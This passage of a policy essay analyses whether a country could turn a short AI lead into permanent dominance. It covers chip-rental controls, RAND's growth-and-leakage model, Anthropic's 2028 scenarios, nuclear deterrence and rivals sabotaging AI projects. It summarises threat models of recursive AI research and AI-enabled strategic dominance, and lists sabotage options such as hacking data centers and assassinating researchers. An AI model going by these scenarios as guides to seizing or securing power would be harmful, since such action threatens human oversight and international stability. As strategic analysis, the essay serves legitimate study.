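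The argument about intelligence applies best to Oracle. A Japanese or Singaporean cloud company isn't subject to the same American surveillance law, and many of the best-documented rentals are from such companies. Visibility is therefore a better argument for moving Chinese tenants to American providers than for leaving the whole market alone. It's also unclear how much an agency can learn. It may find it useful to know that a tenant has kept 20,000 chips busy for three months, but it can't tell from that how good the resulting model is.

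The argument about leverage is better, though the threat to cut off rented computing is much weaker once a developer has finished training and downloaded the weights. A government that planned to wait until China was close to AGI before using the threat would need to know when that was, and companies don't always announce their training runs. Supporters of controls also argue that cheap access to rented chips makes Beijing less willing to bargain for chips it can buy under strict conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as "a path of least resistance" for users that can't buy the hardware.

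If Chinese companies rent a million H100-equivalents at Datasection's Sydney price, they pay roughly $12 billion a year. Only part of that reaches American companies, mostly when the data centers' owners buy chips. The sellers now turning away neoclouds with Chinese tenants evidently expect other buyers to take the chips, so closing the route may cost them little while demand is high, though it would cost them more in a glut.

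Restrictions could also push other countries toward Chinese suppliers. Tan cites forecasts that Southeast Asia's market for shared data center space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. A Malaysian operator that wants to serve Chinese customers without applying to Washington might prefer Huawei's chips once it can get them. China could retaliate as well, since it makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

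As a compromise, BIS could license a Chinese company to rent a moderate number of chips from an approved provider that reported how the company used them and could shut them off. The November rule makes this possible because BIS can approve applications for rentals. Licensing would keep some revenue and some visibility, but it would help only if the permitted clusters were too small to train a frontier model and Chinese developers couldn't rent larger ones elsewhere.

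### How much time it would buy

The catch-up formula gives a rough idea of what the United States would gain by ending foreign rentals. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year and the leader starts with 16 times the follower's training compute. If the follower's compute grew at the rate the Institute for Progress forecast in October, from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in about a year, the follower would catch up in about 1.8 years.

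Without rented chips, China would have started with 3.6 million H100-equivalents and reached 6 million. The leader's advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 20-fold, and the follower would need about 2.1 years. Closing the route completely would therefore add only about four months.

That calculation probably understates the effect on the largest training runs, because it treats every chip as equally useful. Foreign campuses offer big clusters of new chips in one place. If a developer that could have rented the whole DayOne campus in Johor had to use Huawei's Horinger site instead, it would have about a seventh of the computing power for a single run. The same formula then gives about 3.3 years, a delay of a year and a half. But nobody has shown that one Chinese developer had the whole Johor campus, and smugglers would probably replace some of the lost chips.

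To delay China longer, the United States would also have to stop China's computing power from growing by other routes. It would have to catch large smugglers earlier and persuade its allies to keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese factories. Tang reports that some senators want to force the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of that equipment, to match American restrictions. With the original 16-fold advantage, the formula gives a lag of about three years even if Chinese computing power stops growing altogether. To keep a capability to itself for longer than that, the leader would also have to slow the spread of better methods, which chip rules cannot do.

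Waiting until AGI exists to close the routes would waste much of this delay. The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act more than two years ago and it still isn't law, while Chinese developers have usually matched American models in less than a year. The government can act much faster by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models, and could probably stop large American cloud companies from serving Chinese tenants within days. But by the Institute for Progress's figures, nearly four-fifths of the computing power available to China in October was not rented, and most of that is already inside the country.

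## Whether a short lead can become permanent

If the leader can't close the routes in time, another country will reach AGI too. Premise 7 is that the leader also can't use its time as the only country with AGI to stay ahead for good. This is the hardest premise to test, because no country has yet had AI that could fully replace its researchers. A lead of a few months could grow large if AI sped up AI research and the discoveries stayed secret. But the lead would keep growing only if the follower couldn't get the same speed-up. Even then, the leader might not be able to control a rival with nuclear weapons.

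### How a head start could compound

The most discussed possibility is that the leader's AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this "recursion" if the research is fully autonomous, unlike today's research by people with AI's help. AIs that are better at research would build still better ones, so each advance would speed up the next. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei's prediction that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

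Money could have a similar effect. A company with the best model earns more and buys more chips, so it can train a better model and serve more customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on American policy toward China, adds that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so a country with more compute should also improve its algorithms faster. Wide use helps too, because developers learn where their AI fails and collect data to improve it. A leader can also hold its rivals back by denying them chips and models, although a company that withholds its best model loses income it could have spent on chips.

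Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, doubts that self-improving AI favors the leader at all. Suppose a company uses one model to build a second and the second to build a third. A follower that gains access to the third can use it to build a fourth without having paid for the second. Whitfill asks how the company could prevent this, legally or technically. The company could withhold the third model or limit how much any customer uses it. A usage limit would work if automated research takes a lot of computing.

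Whitfill's argument is convincing for a model on public sale, since Alibaba has reportedly already used Claude for AI research. But the follower would need enough chips to run the experiments the model proposed. The leader would also have had the third model before it went on sale, and might have half finished the fourth by then.

### A year of doubled research speed

How much a lead grows can depend heavily on secrecy. In a simple example, the follower starts seven months behind, the recent average for Chinese models. For one year, AI doubles the leader's research speed while the follower's stays the same. The leader makes as much progress as it would normally make in 24 months, and the follower makes 12 months' worth, so if nothing leaks, the gap grows to 19 months. If both then return to normal speed, the follower needs another 19 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of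 that year.

Suppose some of the leader's 12 extra months of discoveries leak during the year, through employees, papers or the answers of commercial models. The last column of the table assumes that software progress normally quadruples each year what a given number of chips can do, an estimate Sytsma also uses.

| Share of the extra discoveries that leaks | Gap at the end of the year | Value of what stays secret |
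|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | Like having 4 times as many chips |
| Half | 13 months | Like having 2 times as many |
| Three-quarters | 10 months | Like having 1.4 times as many |
| All | 7 months | Nothing |

Sytsma assumes that three-quarters of a software speed-up leaks, which would leave the leader only three months further ahead after an extraordinary year. The three-quarters estimate is little more than a guess. Secrets can also leak after that year. If nothing leaked during the year but half of the remaining secrets leaked each year after that, the gap would shrink from 19 months to 13 and then to 10.

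In practice the leader's research wouldn't return to normal speed after a year, and the follower's might speed up too. Suppose instead that research speed doubles permanently for any developer whose AI reaches a certain level. The follower gets there seven months after the leader, which has made 14 months of progress in the meantime, so the gap in progress has doubled. But the follower now also works at double speed and covers those 14 months of progress in seven, so the leader stays seven months ahead on the calendar.

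The leader pulls away permanently only if the follower's research speeds up less than the leader's. That could easily happen, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and a follower with fewer chips could run fewer of them. If the follower's research became only 1.5 times as fast, the leader would gain another six months of progress every year. Leaks could still limit the lead. If they erased 30% of it each year, it would stop growing at 20 months, because the yearly loss would then equal the six months gained.

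### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma's study for RAND builds a fuller version of this contest between growth and leakage. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which a lead feeds on itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful amount of time. The model follows three gaps between a leading and a following economy: x, in the quality of their AI; z, in how widely they deploy it; and h, in hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year at these rates:

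x′ = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ξ + λ₂z + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ψ + λ₃h + μy

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which helps the leader for between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for example because knowledge leaks or the follower invests. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up AI research enough to more than offset the leaks.

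The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn from use (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), and a richer economy buys more hardware (μ). If the leader's hardware advantage is too small for the amount of AI it wants to deploy, the shortage slows deployment (τ). The income gap, y, is x + z when investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful. When investment adjusts slowly, income takes longer to reflect the leader's better AI.

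After the head start fades, the gaps close or widen depending on whether the leaks outweigh the feedback. If hardware is plentiful and λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the gaps close when

λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

The right side is the strength of the loop in which use improves AI and better AI increases use. If hardware is scarce, the main condition becomes

λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ,

where the loop runs through income and new hardware instead. A lead can therefore become self-reinforcing even if AI technology leaks steadily to the follower.

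The table applies the two conditions to four of Sytsma's scenarios, using the study's parameter values. The first number in each pair is the closing force and the second is the feedback, so the gap widens when the second is larger.

| Scenario | λ₁ | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.063 and 0.005 | 0.06 and 0.0005 | The two return to near parity |
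| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.023 and 0.08 | 0.015 and 0.01 | The gap persists but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.04 and 0.81 | 0.02 and 0.09 | The gap becomes enormous |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.005 and 0.015 | The gap becomes enormous |

In the stable-gap scenario, only a hardware shortage stops the leader from pulling away. A worldwide scarcity of chips and electricity might therefore keep a follower from falling further behind for a while, even though it also makes catching up harder.

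### Why half the simulations end in dominance

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In 51% of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get that far ahead. In 21% of the runs the gaps tended to close. In the rest they tended to widen, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years.

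The 51% figure depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that an AI lead reinforces itself. The upper limit has no historical precedent. Sytsma derived it from an estimate that automating AI research would speed up software progress about fourfold, and assumed that half of the progress matters for AI quality and that a quarter of the speed-up doesn't leak.

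Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Among the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ₁, only 82 (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap, and in more than half the gap tended to close. The simulations can't determine whether AI will accelerate its own development faster than the discoveries leak. If it does, the model predicts dominance in nearly 80% of cases, and if it doesn't, in about 5%.

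The length of the head start has little effect on whether the gap closes. With quick investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share in which the gap tended to close stayed at about 20%. This follows largely from the form of the equations, in which a longer head start makes a growing gap larger but doesn't turn a closing gap into a growing one. If the model is right about this, a government that wants a permanent lead should worry less about extending its head start by a year than about leaks and the follower's access to chips.

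Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One package of measures made the leader's hardware harder to expand and weakened the leader's ability to learn from use. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases with a negative λ₁ but only 6% of those with a positive one. China could try something like this by withholding rare-earth magnets, but the United States and its allies control most of the chip industry's important chokepoints. The present leader is therefore better placed to use the measures that work best in the model.

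The model leaves out alliances, assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, and keeps every parameter constant for 20 years. The last assumption probably exaggerates the extreme outcomes, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size. Sytsma also cautions that a decisive economic advantage needn't be permanent, since conditions can change and rivals can respond.

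### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two ways the contest might look in 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. It attracts allies, customers and talented researchers, who help extend it.

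In the second scenario, Washington has left the routes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has pushed companies and government agencies to adopt them faster than their American counterparts have. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheaper AI services around the world from data centers full of older chips. China can export those chips because it meets much of its own demand with American ones.

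Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, and it asks the government to restrict their access to chips, promote American AI abroad and act against companies that distill its models. The essay links adopting these policies to a good outcome and not adopting them to a bad one. It doesn't consider a future in which the United States adopts all of them and China still catches up.

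The predicted lag of 12 to 24 months is nevertheless plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. For an 11-fold advantage, the earlier catch-up formula gives a lag of 1.5 to 2.6 years, depending on whether Chinese compute keeps growing. The claim that the lead would keep growing has less support. Anthropic bases it on a feedback loop between compute and algorithms, but doesn't estimate how strong that loop is.

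Even in the favorable scenario, China has AI by 2030 that is as good as the best American models of 2028, so the United States is far from having permanent exclusivity. Anthropic objects to calling the contest a race because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won.

### Countries without a frontier model

A permanent lead over Europe or Japan is more likely than one over China. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, expects countries that don't build their own frontier models to fall further and further behind. American companies can use their best models to develop the next ones and spend the revenue on chips. They can also restrict outsiders' access to these models, which makes them harder to imitate.

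Leicht thinks a lead of a few months matters little in some fields today. If a European company learns of a new material a few months after an American company does, but both need two years to start production, the delay changes little. The delay would matter more if factories became highly automated, because the American company could build, test and improve its product in quick cycles and begin each cycle earlier. The company might also patent the results before anyone else found them.

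The cost of entry may also be rising. Leicht estimates that a group of US allies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive model, and that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion. The group would also need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, so the US government could probably block the project.

These countries do have some leverage, because the leader would depend on them too. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and someone still has to test and manufacture any medicine that AI designs. Leicht thinks such bottlenecks could give these countries a share of the gains without a frontier model of their own.

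### Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

A leader might try to make its advantage permanent by disarming or conquering its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI could end nuclear deterrence only if it let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon considers both unlikely.

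A disarming attack on a rival would have to find and hit its submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A smarter AI wouldn't solve this, because it would still lack some of the necessary information. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in a private room, for example, no computer elsewhere can predict the result. The rival could also add decoys or move missile submarines into inland lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai.

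A cyberattack on the systems that control a rival's weapons would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government. The rival could also keep its most important systems disconnected from outside networks.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a rival from smuggling nuclear bombs in or sending them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

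Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and a weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea already deters a country whose economy is many hundreds of times the size of its own. That disparity is larger than the one Sytsma's hundredfold income gap would create between two countries of equal population. So the leading country could have a decisive economic advantage and still be unable to dictate to China.

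This protection applies only to countries with secure nuclear forces, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help a leading country seize territory that matters less to a nuclear rival. The protection also does not stop the economic gap from growing.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Fearon. They think a country that alone had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks this would be very difficult even for an early superintelligence, and that dozens of warheads might survive an ingenious attack. Fearon's argument seems strongest for the first years after AGI, when the leader would still have to build whatever weapons its AI designed. It's much harder to be confident in the argument once the leader has been extending its lead for 20 years.

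### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals might act before a short lead becomes permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one country lasting dominance, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. States might fear that a rival would gain a strategic advantage or lose control of its AI. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade the leading country to hold back.

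Frontier AI is vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centers are difficult to hide or put underground, that most developers have lax security, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity. They range from hacking and covertly cutting cables and power lines, through assassinating researchers and firing missiles at data centers, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country.

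Delaney estimates the chance that such a standoff would slow AI development by breaking the prediction into three steps:

| Step, assuming the previous ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
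| All three | 25% |

These are one researcher's judgments, but they help show where the uncertainty lies. A six-month delay would erase most of a seven-month lead, but only a quarter to a half of the lead in Anthropic's favorable scenario.

Critics object that AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the point that would justify an attack, and argue that a vague threat can still deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what a pilot would have to do to get shot down, but the possibility makes Russia more careful. David Abecassis worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years.

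Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a government would lose about as much by abandoning an AI project as by having it sabotaged. That seems right for a government determined to go ahead. But Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a government would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. The threat could therefore shorten a country's lead even if it didn't persuade the country to stop.

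The danger of war is harder to assess. China might reasonably expect an attack on American soil to bring severe retaliation, and nuclear powers have never fought a major war directly with each other. China would have little reason to take that risk if it expected to match American AI within a few months. Sabotage therefore becomes more likely as other ways of catching up fail. Chip controls that gave the United States a growing lead would also give China a stronger motive to attack.

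### What a temporary lead can buy

A country can keep some of what it gained from a lead after losing it. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and it reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Those fixes will still protect users after China has an equally good model. An attacker who had such a model first could also make lasting gains, because a government can't recover secrets once someone has copied them.

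The United States might also keep its customers and standards even if it lost its technical lead. If other countries build their hospitals, banks and ministries around American AI, replacing it later would be expensive. They might still switch if Chinese AI were good enough and much cheaper.

A leader could instead use its lead to improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, argues that a larger lead gives a country more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. A country 12 months ahead could pause for nine months to test its systems and still be first, but one four months ahead would lose its lead if it paused that long.

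Forethought also explains why that time might not be available. A rival may speed up when it sees the leader accelerating, and if it steals the leader's weights, the lead in capability disappears immediately. A government that has justified its program as a race against China may find it politically difficult to stop just before the end.

Anthropic hopes a large American lead would make China more willing to cooperate on AI safety. The United States tried to use its atomic monopoly in a similar way. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused.
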